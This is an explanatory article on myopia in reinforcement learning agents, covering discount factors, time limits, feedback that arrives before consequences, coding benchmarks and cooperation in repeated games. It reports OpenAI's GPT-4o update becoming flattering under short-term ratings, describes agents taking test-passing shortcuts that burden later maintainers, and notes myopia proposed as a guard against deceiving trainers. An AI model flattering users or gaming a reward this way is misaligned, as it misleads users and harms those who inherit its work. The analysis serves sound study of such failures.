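# Myopia in Reinforcement Learning Agents: How Long-Term and Social Consequences Are Left Out, and How to Test for Them

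## What a myopic agent leaves out

An artificial agent is myopic if it gives little or no weight to outcomes beyond a short horizon. The term comes up most often in reinforcement learning, where software acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns by trial and error to collect more of it. An agent can earn a high reward and still cause harm that appears later, provoke the people and programs it deals with, or use up something it will need again.

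In one public example, SourceHut (2025), a small company that hosts programmers' source code, told its users on 17 March 2025 that aggressive web crawlers were disrupting its site. These programs download web pages in bulk, here to gather training text for large language models (LLMs). The company had already spent two weeks on the same problem from 23 January, instead of developing features or answering support emails. By March it had blocked several cloud providers, including Google's and Microsoft's, and was running a program that leads crawlers into a maze of junk pages. After a week it added a small computing puzzle that a visitor's browser has to solve, and declared the matter closed. But on 6 June 2026 SourceHut (2026) reported that a botnet had got past its usual defences and made the site unstable again.

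DeVault (2025), the company's founder, reported dozens of brief outages a week in *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, and said that fighting the crawlers took between a fifth and all of his time each week. The crawlers fetched everything they could find, including pages that took the server a lot of work to produce, and ignored robots.txt, the file in which a site lists what automated visitors may fetch. Corbet (2025), in *Fighting the AI scraperbot scourge*, described the same trouble at the Linux news site LWN and noted that the operators do not seem to talk to one another or share what they download. Each takes its own copy of the same archive, which adds to the load on the site.

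Two research groups have since used the SourceHut incident to illustrate what self-interested software can do to a shared service: Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, and Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Both groups describe the crawlers as "competing". SourceHut did not name the operators or say how the crawlers were built, and a simple loop that follows every link could behave this way without any learning. The incident is therefore a useful example of what gets left out, but it is not evidence about training.

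### Reward, return and episode

Suppose someone did train a crawler by reinforcement learning. The standard description, as in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is a Markov decision process, which has five parts. The state is the situation at a given step, such as which pages the crawler already holds and how fast the server is responding. The actions are what the agent can do in that state, such as sending one request or a thousand. The transition probabilities specify how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. The reward function assigns a number to each transition, perhaps the count of new pages. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a delayed reward is worth.

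The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts that rule. The aim, in the wording of *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), is a policy that maximises the expected discounted return. The return is a sum of rewards in which each further step of delay multiplies the weight by γ once more:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. Only r₀ counts when γ is 0, but distant rewards still matter when γ is close to 1.

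An episode is one complete run of the task. According to *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, and the environment then resets to a standard starting state. In the usual setting, one episode has no effect on the next, as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states explicitly. Designers sometimes also set a maximum length so that an agent does not stay stuck for a long time in an uninteresting part of the task. Ending an episode at this limit is a truncation if the consequences of the agent's actions would have continued past it.

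The discount factor γ and the end of the episode can each remove a consequence from the return. Suppose a crawler can either fetch 100 pages today, after which the site blocks it for good, or fetch 40 pages a day for five days. With γ at 0.9 per day, the patient option has a return of about 164 and the greedy one 100. If γ is 0, or if the episode ends after the first day whatever γ is, the patient option's return falls to 40 and the greedy one's stays at 100. The site still blocks the greedy crawler in those two cases, but the return no longer includes the later pages that the block prevents it from fetching.

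### Other agents and shared stocks

Much of what the crawlers left out concerned other parties. In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, but everyone ends up worse off if they all do it. Piche and colleagues contrast this with a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, so two players have no reason to cooperate. In a social dilemma, the total payoff is not fixed, so restraint can leave everyone better off.

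The public goods game that Willis and colleagues use illustrates this. Each player either keeps one unit or contributes it. The contributions are doubled and split equally among all players, including those who kept their unit. With four players, each gets 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if no one does, but a player who free-rides while the other three contribute gets 2.5. Payoffs depend only on the current round, so unless the other players respond to what happened last time, a selfish agent will free-ride whether it has perfect foresight or none.

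A common-pool resource is a shared stock, such as a forest, that anyone can draw on and that overuse can deplete, so what players take now affects what they can take later. In the version that Willis and colleagues use, a restrained player takes half of an equal share of the stock, an intensive player takes the whole share, and what remains then regrows. Regrowth replaces the harvest if everybody shows restraint, but if everybody extracts intensively from a full stock, it drops to zero and never recovers.

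Even under those rules, foresight is not enough to prevent overharvesting. Four players who start with a full stock of 16 can each take 2 a round indefinitely. If one player takes 4 once, the stock grows back to only 13.5 and needs several more rounds to recover. Every player, including the one who took extra, loses about 0.7 from the smaller harvests. The player who took extra still ends up 1.3 ahead, while the group as a whole ends up 0.8 behind. An agent that gives every future round full weight but counts only its own reward would therefore still overdraw, as long as the others did not react.

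A web server fits this picture imperfectly because its capacity comes back when the load drops. It is closer to another example from Willis and colleagues, a rate-limited programming interface that many AI assistants share, where too much use slows the service for everyone. An overload also doesn't always take several crawlers. Traffic from Amazon repeatedly took down the developer Xe Iaso's code repository service, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Open Source Devs Say AI Crawlers Dominate Traffic*. That account describes one party harming another rather than a dilemma among crawlers.

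### Three omissions

An agent can leave out any of the following:

- Its own later rewards. The crawler takes 100 pages today and forgoes the 200 it could have had by the end of the week.
- The later responses of others, who may retaliate, stop trusting the agent, or pass on word of its conduct, which then becomes its reputation. SourceHut shut out entire cloud networks, and customers there with a legitimate reason to connect had to write in and ask for an exception.
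- The changing state of a resource. Each restrained harvest leaves a stock that can grow back, and the agent extracts as if the stock would be full next time regardless.

These omissions overlap, because a ban or an empty stock also lowers the agent's later reward, but they need different fixes. A higher γ or a longer episode can bring the agent's own later rewards back into the return. It does much less to account for the responses of others if the agent trained only with partners who did not respond. A similar problem arises even when the partners are learning too. In what Piche and colleagues call naive multi-agent training, each agent learns from its own reward as if the others were a fixed part of the environment, so the update ignores how its conduct changes what the others learn. A selfish agent also ignores a loss that falls entirely on somebody else, however long its horizon.

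### Training, reasoning and behaviour

LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of this subject, has a reference entry on myopia by Dakara and abramdemski. They define it as a tendency to put short-term outcomes first, with the extreme case being an agent that considers only immediate rewards. This definition doesn't specify whether the myopia is in the agent's training, reasoning or behaviour. Myopic training rewards only near outcomes, because γ is 0 or the episodes are short. Myopic reasoning means the agent considers only near outcomes when choosing an action. Myopic behaviour means the agent's choices look short-sighted to an observer, whatever the cause.

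The forum essay *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes how an agent is trained from how it reasons, and illustrates the difference with a toy case. A button gives the agent +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. Training that scores each episode by itself favours pressing it. But most training environments contain no such button. Their episodes are independent, so an agent that cares about later episodes and one that does not can take the same actions and earn the same rewards. Training then does not select between them, even though they would act differently if the button were added.

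Experiments have shown that short-sighted training does not always produce short-sighted behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, set γ to 0 and had each agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowered the agent's immediate reward by half a point and raised its next reward by one point. Steady cooperation therefore earned 0 per step and steady defection −0.5, but an agent that learns only from present reward should defect. With a plain learning algorithm, agents almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the agents then often cooperated. The reward and γ were unchanged, but the added selection step favoured learners that were benefiting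 from their own earlier cooperation.

Q-learning, another standard algorithm, went wrong even without such a step. It keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, and in three of five runs the agent cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. An agent that mostly repeats itself tends to cooperate just after cooperating, when the reward is 0, and to defect just after defecting, when the reward is −0.5. The estimates for the two actions can therefore end up close, although defecting is always half a point better at the moment of choice. The result shows that setting γ to 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour. It does not show how a large model trained on short episodes would reason, because these tiny learners do not reason about the future in any interesting sense.

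Myopic reasoning also does not guarantee myopic behaviour. Suppose an agent cares only about the present episode but expects its predecessor to have reasoned exactly as it does. If both press the button, the present agent gets +1 from its own press and −10 from its predecessor's, for a total of −9. If both refrain, it gets 0, so it may refrain even though it cares only about the present episode. *Open Problems with Myopia* adds that an agent could myopically pursue the goal of not pressing the button. Any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so behaviour alone cannot establish how far ahead an agent looks.

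It is just as easy to mistake far-sighted behaviour for short-termism. In the 20-round resource game of Willis and colleagues, the group does best if everyone shows restraint for 19 rounds and then extracts intensively in the last, when the stock has no further use. An observer who saw only round 20 would wrongly conclude that the agents were short-sighted. Greedy play can also arise when later rewards do count. Piche and colleagues trained LLM agents on a return that included later rounds, but naive multi-agent training still led them to play greedily in all three games. An agent can neglect a reward that is part of its return by failing to learn from it. In *Learned Impatience?*, Poensgen (2019) proposed that people's behaviour drifts towards impatience because the soonest consequences of an action are plausibly the easiest to learn from. This hypothesis is about people, but it doesn't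 obviously depend on anything specific to them.

Before concluding that an agent drained a stock because it is myopic, a tester needs to check which rewards counted in training, and up to what point. The tester also needs to calculate what a far-sighted agent with the same reward would have done, because if it would also have drained the stock, the behaviour is not a sign of myopia. The test itself has to include the consequence, such as a stock that really falls or a partner who really remembers. If the agent still ignores the consequence, the tester needs to find out why. Krueger and colleagues warn that an agent may fail to pursue an incentive because of limited capacity, too little training or chance, so they made their environments simple enough that these explanations were unlikely. Someone then has to decide whether to change the agent at all, since some researchers want myopic agents,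 in the hope that an agent which never gives up reward now for reward later has no reason to deceive the people training it.

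## Working out which later outcomes the training reward counts

A tester can do much of this check on paper. It takes the training configuration, the rule that produces the reward, and a list of what the suspect action causes and when. The procedure is:

1. Establish what one step is. It may be a tick of a simulator's clock, one token (a word or part of a word) from a language model, or a whole exchange with a user.
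2. List the action's consequences, good and bad, with the number of steps until each one arrives.
3. Cross out the consequences that the reward does not measure, including any that arrive after somebody has already given the score.
4. Cross out those that arrive after the episode ends, unless the training method adds an estimate of what lies beyond the end.
5. Multiply each remaining consequence by γ once for every step of delay and add up the results. Do the same for the alternative action. Training favours whichever has the larger total.

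Suppose a software agent has to fix a bug and can either take a shortcut or make a careful fix. The shortcut earns a reward of 10 immediately but loses 1 in each of the next 20 steps, because the agent has to keep repairing the side effects. The careful fix earns 0 and has no later penalties. If all rewards and penalties count in full, the shortcut totals −10, so the agent should avoid it.

### Discounting and the effective horizon

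The shortcut's discounted return is:

G = 10 − (γ + γ² + … + γ²⁰) = 10 − γ(1 − γ²⁰)/(1 − γ)

The second form sums the series and holds for any γ below 1. With γ at 0.9, the 20 penalties total 7.9, so the shortcut raises the return by 2.1. With γ at 0.95, they total 12.2, and the shortcut lowers the return by 2.2. The effect changes sign at about 0.928, so an agent with a discount factor below that takes the shortcut, which is the correct choice by the standard of its own return.

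The same multiplication gives the weight of any single delayed reward:

| γ | Weight after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | practically 0 | 10 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 100 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 1,000 steps |

The effective horizon in the last column is the discounted return from a reward of 1 at every step forever. This return is S = 1 + γ + γ² + …, and multiplying by γ gives γS = γ + γ² + γ³ + …. Subtracting the second series from the first leaves S − γS = 1, so S = 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, the return equals the total of 100 undiscounted rewards of 1. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, call this quantity the planning horizon.

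The effective horizon is a rule of thumb, not a cut-off. A reward one effective horizon away still has a weight of about 0.37, and over a third of the total weight lies further out. Losses within the horizon can also outweigh a gain without deterring the agent. With γ at 0.92, the effective horizon is 12.5 steps, and the losses from the shortcut already exceed its gain after 12 steps. The agent takes the shortcut anyway, because the discounted losses add up to only 9.3. Calculating the discounted sum for the consequence in question is safer than relying on the effective horizon.

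The length of a step also matters. With γ at 0.99, the effective horizon is under two minutes if the agent acts once a second and over three months if it acts once a day. Making an agent act ten times as often without changing γ cuts its horizon in clock time to a tenth.

### Time limits

An agent that doesn't discount at all will still take the shortcut if the episode ends soon enough. With γ at 1 and n steps left after the shortcut, the return is 10 − n for any n up to 20, which is positive if the episode ends fewer than 10 steps later. Discounting and early endings also compound each other:

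| γ | Episode ends 5 steps later | 10 steps later | 15 steps later | 20 or more steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +6.3 | +4.1 | +2.9 | +2.1 |
| 0.95 | +5.7 | +2.4 | −0.2 | −2.2 |
| 0.99 | +5.1 | +0.5 | −3.9 | −8.0 |
| 1 | +5 | 0 | −5 | −10 |

In an episode of 1,000 steps, this affects only the last few. In an episode of 20 steps, it affects half of them, and it can affect all of them if the agent can't tell how much time is left. Suppose the shortcut comes up once per 20-step episode, at a random step. On average, 9.5 of its penalties fall inside the episode, so with γ = 1 it earns +0.5 on average. An agent that doesn't know the time left does best by always taking the shortcut, even at the first step, where the return is −9. In 30-step episodes, an average of 13 penalties fall inside the episode, so the same agent does best by never taking it.

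*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a two-state example of the problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, where it receives a reward of −1 at every step. If the episode stops after a fixed number of steps, the best policy is to stay in A until the last step and then jump.

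Whether that is a fault depends on the task. A true termination is an event in the environment after which nothing more can happen to the agent, such as reaching the goal or crashing. A fixed deadline can also be part of the task, as in a timed match, and then the agent is right to ignore what follows. For such tasks, Pardo and colleagues recommend including the remaining time in the agent's input. When they did this with a simulated one-legged robot, it learned to throw itself forward just before the deadline, which gained distance but would have led to a fall if the episode had continued.

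A truncation differs from a true ending because the agent will later face the outcomes that the time limit cut off. Time limits are still useful in training, since frequent resets expose the agent to more varied situations, but it is a mistake to treat the limit as if nothing happens after it.

The repair uses a value estimate, v̂(s), which is the agent's learned prediction of the return from state s onwards. After each step, many algorithms move the estimate for the state the agent has just left towards a target:

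y = r + γv̂(s′)

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the next state. Building one estimate on another is called bootstrapping. Nothing follows a true termination, so the target there is r alone. Pardo and colleagues describe using r alone at a time limit as a common mistake. They keep the second term there, so that the target still includes a prediction of the future rewards that the training run cut off.

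Suppose the episode stops 5 steps after the shortcut and γ is 1. If only the costs inside the episode are counted, the shortcut's total is +5. If v̂ for the last state is −15, matching the 15 costs still to come, adding it gives the correct total of −10.

The correction made a large difference in the experiments of Pardo and colleagues. They trained the one-legged robot in episodes of only 200 steps, and with the correction it learned to hop for at least a million steps. Another agent had to push a cube to one target after another, and trained in episodes of 50 steps, usually enough for one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, it reached far more targets with the correction than an agent trained without it. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports that the same change significantly improved results in simulated walking tasks, especially in the two where agents reached the time limit most readily.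 It adds that researchers often overlook the handling of time limits or leave it undocumented, so an auditor may have to read the training code.

The correction is only as accurate as the prediction v̂. If every training episode begins with an undamaged program and stops 5 steps after the shortcut, the agent never receives the penalties at steps 6 to 20, so v̂ has no data to learn them from. Pardo and colleagues suggest starting episodes from sufficiently varied states, which in this example would have to include programs that already contain the damage.

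### Language models: no discounting, and nothing after the end

Language models are usually trained with γ set to 1, which means that later rewards within an episode are not discounted. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) surveyed published methods in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* and found that nearly all training frameworks use this value. In the standard set-up, however, an episode is only a single response, which ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches a maximum length. Each step is one token, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. The model typically receives one reward at the end of the response, such as a score for a correct answer, and 0 at every earlier step. With γ at 1, every token in the response therefore has the same return, which is the final score.

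Setting γ to 1 gives the first token of a long answer as much weight as the last, but it has no effect on whether the reward counts what happens after the answer ends. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) makes this explicit in its mathematics. After the end-of-sequence token, the process enters a state that it never leaves and that carries no reward, so nothing is added to the total whatever the value of γ.

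Stopping a response at the maximum length can be a truncation in the sense above, since the model might have gone on to a correct answer. *Hista and Numca* (2026) treats reaching the limit as terminal, like finishing a response. Bootstrapping would need a value estimate, and Yang and colleagues report that methods without one dominate current practice. Some designers deliberately make the limit part of the task. One method in the survey gives zero reward to any response over a set length and tightens the limit during training, so that the model learns to reason more briefly.

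Episodes are longer for agents that work over many turns, but they end in the same way. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent alternates between its own outputs and the environment's responses, and receives a single reward when the interaction ends. *EPO* (2025) uses γ = 1 and a success-or-failure reward on the last turn for two simulated environments, ALFWorld and SciWorld.

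The choice of γ matters inside such an episode. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on AppWorld, where a task can take dozens of operations across several applications. One task is to move a wake-up alarm earlier and turn off the other alarms. AppWorld's automatic checks inspect the final state, but they also ran the checks after every turn, so that the agent earned credit as it made progress. When they set γ to 0.95, the agents made shorter attempts and failed at the harder tasks, and γ = 1 gave better results at all three model sizes. This is unsurprising, since at 0.95 a reward 40 turns away has a weight of only 0.13. With the largest model, a rival method that uses 0.95 by default completed 57 per cent of the standard test tasks, against 75 per cent for a basic method that rewarded only the outcome. Ma and colleagues attribute the rival method's poor result to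 the discounting.

Even with γ at 1, the return in these experiments stops when the agent declares the task complete or reaches the turn limit. Suppose the 10 in the bug-fixing example is the score for passing the tests, and the 20 costs fall on whoever works on the program next. The shortcut's return is then +10 at γ = 1, and giving the agent a hundred more turns to finish the task doesn't change that. The designer would have to put some of the later work into the same episode, or subtract an estimate of its cost from the final score. (Whether an agent may come to care about later episodes anyway is a separate question, which belongs with the case for limiting foresight.)

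A γ below 1 in a language-model configuration may only penalise long answers. If the only reward comes at the end, discounting per token makes a correct answer worth less the longer it is. With γ at 0.999, a correct answer is worth about 0.82 after 200 tokens and 0.37 after 1,000. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this to shorten responses to mathematics problems, and reports that on average the discounted models were as accurate as the undiscounted ones. The comparison somewhat favours discounting, because the experimenters chose γ from values that had at least matched the undiscounted accuracy in training. The return in this setup doesn't include the later consequences of the answer, so γ doesn't affect how much they count.

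### Why designers choose short horizons

A short horizon can be a sensible response to limited data, because returns are noisier over longer horizons. Suppose the reward at each step contains independent random noise with a variance of 1, and the task goes on indefinitely. With a discount factor of γ, this noise gives the discounted return a variance of 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, or 1/(1 − γ²). That is about 5 when γ is 0.9, 50 when it is 0.99 and 500 when it is 0.999.

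In the bug-fixing example, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 changes the value of the shortcut only from −8.0 to −9.8, because all its harm occurs within 20 steps. But it multiplies the variance by ten, so the agent would need nearly seven times as many samples to conclude with the same confidence that the shortcut is a bad idea. The higher γ gives more weight to rewards hundreds of steps later, which the shortcut doesn't affect, so they add only noise. A designer who knew that no action had effects beyond 20 steps would be right to keep γ at 0.99.

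Lefebvre and Durand study the same trade-off for an agent that plans with an imperfect model of its environment. They measure how much value such an agent loses compared with one that has a perfect model and a sufficiently long horizon. The loss is at most the sum of what they call bias and variance. Bias is the value a short horizon would lose even with a perfect model, and variance is the further loss from errors in the model. More data reduces the variance but does not change the bias, so a short horizon makes most sense when data are scarce.

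The size of the bias depends on how much actions change what happens next. Lefebvre and Durand measure this with action variation. For each pair of actions in the same state, they add up the absolute differences in the probability of each possible next state. Action variation is the largest such total in the environment, and it ranges from 0 to 2. At 0, the agent's actions don't affect the next state, so an agent with γ at 0 loses nothing. Their example is a recommender system, which a designer can treat this way if today's recommendation doesn't affect the outcome of tomorrow's. An auditor should ask for evidence of that condition, because it fails if recommendations change what people want or whether they come back.

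Lefebvre and Durand also argue that short horizons may suit agents that see only part of their situation. If an agent cannot distinguish a sound program from one with hidden damage, the shortcut and the careful fix appear to have the same result. They prove that action variation measured on the agent's observations can never exceed action variation measured on the underlying states. A second result, on how much value varies between situations, supports the same conclusion, but it requires the agent's policy to remain accurate for the true states, and they describe the bound as quite loose. Planning further ahead may therefore be of little benefit to a poorly informed agent. The hidden damage still occurs, though, and a designer who cares about it would do better to let the agent see it than to lengthen the agent's horizon.

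Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, asks how large γ has to be for the optimal policy to stop changing. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, there is always a threshold, γ*, such that a single policy is optimal for every γ between γ* and 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal. Denis calls any γ below the threshold "myopic", even one well above 0. In the bug-fixing example, γ* is about 0.928, so an agent with γ at 0.99 makes the same choice as one with γ at 0.9999.

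However, γ* depends on the environment and can be very close to 1. In Denis's example, an agent can stay where it is for a small reward, ε, at every step, or walk H steps without any reward to a place where it earns the maximum at every step. If the maximum is 1, staying is worth ε/(1 − γ) and walking is worth γᴴ/(1 − γ), so the agent stays if ε is greater than γᴴ. With ε at 0.01, the agent needs a γ above 0.63 to walk 10 steps, above 0.955 to walk 100 and above 0.9954 to walk 1,000. The common setting of 0.99 is high enough for the 100-step walk but too low for the 1,000-step walk. A designer who doesn't know the distance in advance can't tell whether γ is high enough.

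Denis adds that even the right γ may not be enough, because the values of the better and worse policies can be almost equal near the threshold. With γ at 0.93, the shortcut is worth −0.17 and the careful fix is worth 0. A learner whose estimates can be off by half a point could easily choose the shortcut.

Together, these results give a designer no general recommendation, because raising γ above the threshold to include a later consequence can make learning impractical. An auditor has an easier job, which is to calculate the threshold for one particular consequence, as in the bug-fixing example, and compare it with the designer's γ.

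### Feedback given before the consequences arrive

The third step of the audit is to check what the reward measures, because the reward can also leave out later consequences. This happens easily when people provide it. A user who rates an answer straight away is rating how it looks at that moment. If bad advice in the answer causes trouble a month later, the rating already in the training data won't reflect that.

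In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model overly flattering and agreeable. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape the model's behaviour. It says that in this update the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, so the model gave answers that were supportive but disingenuous. OpenAI restored an earlier version and said it would change how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

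This is a company's diagnosis of its own product, and the post gives no measurements of how much the ratings contributed. But the bug-fixing example illustrates the mechanism. The flattering answer earns its 10 when the user presses the button, and there is no button for the 20 later harms, so the ratings reward a model for flattering. A higher γ would not have helped, and neither would longer conversations if users still rated each answer as soon as they read it.

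If a rater foresees an answer's later harms and rates it lower because of them, the reward includes those harms. But foreseeing them may require the knowledge that the question was asked to obtain. Developers can instead wait for the outcome, which is slow, or show the rater a simulated one, a training method discussed further under retraining. OpenAI's proposal to weight long-term satisfaction is a form of waiting. It should catch answers that users come to regret, but not flattery that they continue to enjoy.

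### Delayed costs in coding tasks

Software is convenient for testing whether an agent's choices cause delayed harm, since later tasks build on earlier code. Most coding benchmarks miss this harm because they stop after testing the agent's work on one task. Several benchmarks from 2026 continue from the code that the agent left behind. In *SWE-Milestone* (2026), the overall scores of 12 frontier models fell from over 80 per cent on isolated tasks to 38 per cent in continuous development. The drop could have several causes, including errors that carry over from one task to the next.

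Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) designed the tasks in *SlopCodeBench* so that early design decisions would matter later. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent writes a program that searches Python files, and later specifications add other programming languages and more complex kinds of search. An agent that has written Python-specific logic throughout has to rewrite much of it, while one that built an extensible design does not. At each stage the agent receives the new specification and its own earlier code, but never the tests or a record of its previous reasoning.

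None of the 15 models solved any problem from beginning to end. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8 per cent of the stages. Each stage's tests include those from all earlier stages, so one early mistake can make the model fail every later stage. The figure was 28.1 per cent when counting only the current stage's own tests.

The code also became harder to read by the benchmark's measures. One measure, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with many branches. It rose in 77 per cent of the agents' runs. Orlanski and colleagues found that it had also risen in 53 per cent of 473 human-written projects over their recorded history. The comparison is rough because the agents were building small programs from scratch, while many of the human projects were already mature.

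An instruction to avoid sloppy code made the initial code better, but in most cases the code still deteriorated afterwards. The instruction also didn't improve the test results. With GPT 5.5, erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the strict score fell too, from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent. If tangled code were the main reason for failures at later stages, cleaner code should have raised that score.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on up to 20 rounds of changes to a real project, weighting each round's result by γ to the power of the round number, with γ at 1 or higher. Values above 1 make later rounds count more, which reverses ordinary discounting. With γ at 1.1, the twentieth round counts about six times as much as the first. As Chen and colleagues raised γ, models from MiniMax, OpenAI and DeepSeek fell in the rankings, and those from Kimi, GLM and Qwen rose. The researchers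 conjecture that the developers' training strategies differ. The rankings alone can't confirm this, because γ is part of the scoring rule and doesn't show what discount factor was used in training.

None of these designs separates the effect of an agent's earlier work from the difficulty of the later task. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated the two by running each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from code the agent had produced in one or two earlier tasks. The instructions, model and hidden tests were the same in both runs. Over 1,996 such pairs, agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. The gap was 14 points when the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass.

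Most of that gap came from pairs in which the starting code already failed earlier tests, about two-thirds of the total. Agents almost never repaired those failures. When the starting code passed every earlier test and had not already solved the new task, agents did about as well from their own code as from the developers' (2.7 points better from their own, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1).

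Much of the decline in the other benchmarks' scores therefore seems to come from earlier tasks that the agent never completed correctly, and a reward based on the hidden tests would have penalised those failures at the time. Pan and colleagues found no measurable later harm of the kind that such tests would miss, but their agents made only one or two changes, typically small, to projects that people had written, so most of the design was still human. In SlopCodeBench the agent writes the whole program and has to build on its own design for up to eight stages. Nobody has yet run the paired comparison over that many stages, where a poor early design would have more time to cause trouble.

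## Calculating when cooperation pays a learning agent

A delayed penalty is harder to calculate when it depends on how another agent responds. Bad code needs the same repairs whoever inherits it, but a cheated partner may retaliate, forgive or never find out. To predict what a far-sighted selfish agent would do in a test, the tester has to specify how the other agents respond and then compare discounted returns as before.

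### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard two-player social dilemma, and its simplest version is the donation game. Each player either cooperates, which lowers its own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, or defects, which changes neither payoff. The benefit b is larger than the cost c. With b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 0. If only one player cooperates, it earns −1 and the defector earns 3. In a single round, defecting therefore earns 1 more whatever the other player does.

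Repetition can change this. Suppose the co-player cooperates until the agent first defects and then defects forever, a strategy known as grim trigger. An agent that always cooperates has a return of 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + …, or 2/(1 − γ). An agent that defects straight away gets 3 and then nothing. Cooperating pays if 2/(1 − γ) is greater than 3, which means γ above 1/3. In general:

(b − c)/(1 − γ) > b, which simplifies to γ > c/b

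Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't help, because the agent faces the same comparison in every round. For a prisoner's dilemma with other payoffs, the same steps give γ > (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the reward for defecting against a cooperator, R is the reward for mutual cooperation and P is the reward for mutual defection.

Many tests end at random. If the game continues after each round with probability p, the agent reaches the second round with probability p, the third with probability p², and so on. A reward t rounds away then has a weight of γᵗ × pᵗ, which is (γp)ᵗ. The product γp takes the place of γ, and the condition becomes:

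γp > c/b

With γ at 0.9, the continuation probability p has to exceed 0.37 for cooperation to be worthwhile. If p is 0.5, games last two rounds on average, and γ has to exceed 0.67. If p is 1/3 or less, even an agent that doesn't discount should defect.

For a language model trained with γ = 1, only p matters, and games must last more than 1.5 rounds on average for cooperation to pay. This assumes that each training episode covered a whole game, since otherwise the return would not have included later rounds.

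A threshold of 1/3 is low, equivalent to an effective horizon of 1.5 rounds, so discounting can't explain why an agent with a γ of 0.9 per round defects against grim trigger. But in a simulated world where each round takes 110 steps, a γ of 0.99 per step is only about 0.331 per round, just below the threshold, and defecting becomes the better choice.

### A known last round

The calculation changes if both players know when the game will end. In a ten-round game without discounting, an agent playing against grim trigger earns 20 by cooperating throughout, but 21 by defecting only in the tenth round, because the co-player has no time left to retaliate. A far-sighted co-player can work this out too and will also defect in round ten. The agent then earns 18 if it cooperates for nine rounds and 19 if it starts defecting in round nine. Once both players defect from round nine, it pays to start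 in round eight, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Two players who both reason this way defect in every round and earn 0 each, when they could have earned 20 each by cooperating.

A forum post, *How do we really escape Prisoners’ Dilemmas?*, describes the same unravelling as a process of adaptation. A strategy that defects only in the last round displaces one that never defects first, then is displaced by one that defects in the last two rounds, and so on. The post adds that a random ending doesn't prevent this if the players know an upper limit on the number of rounds. So a tester who picks the length at random but tells the agents that no game exceeds 50 rounds reintroduces the problem, at least in theory.

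People often don't behave this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions informal experiments, reported by Raiffa in the early 1950s, in which subjects didn't follow the backward reasoning, whether or not they had been tutored. The argument requires each player to expect the other to follow it to the end, and a player who doubts this may do better by cooperating for a while.

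So a tester can't tell from defection alone whether an agent is myopic when the length of the game is known. A myopic agent would defect from the start, and so would a very far-sighted one that expected its co-player to do the same. A scripted co-player removes the ambiguity if the agent knows the script. Against grim trigger, defecting from the start earns only 3, so a far-sighted agent should cooperate for nine rounds and defect only in the tenth. Hiding the round number also helps with small learning agents that observe only the previous round. It is less reliable with a language model, which can count the rounds in its own transcript.

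### When a cooperative policy is stable

Grim trigger was a fixed script in the calculation above. If both players are learning, the tester also needs to know whether each has a reason to keep the policy that makes the other cooperate. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived conditions for this in several kinds of social dilemma.

Their agents mainly use Q-learning, with a separate estimate, Q(o, a), of the return from each action a after each observation o. After each batch of experience, the agents update these estimates by bootstrapping from the highest estimate for the next observation. An agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability ε it explores by picking one at random.

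To find out whether a policy can last, Geng and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Choose a candidate policy, which prescribes one action for each possible observation, and assume that every agent follows it.
2. For each observation, calculate the discounted return from taking each action once and following the policy from then on.
3. Check that the prescribed action has the strictly highest return at every observation and for every agent.

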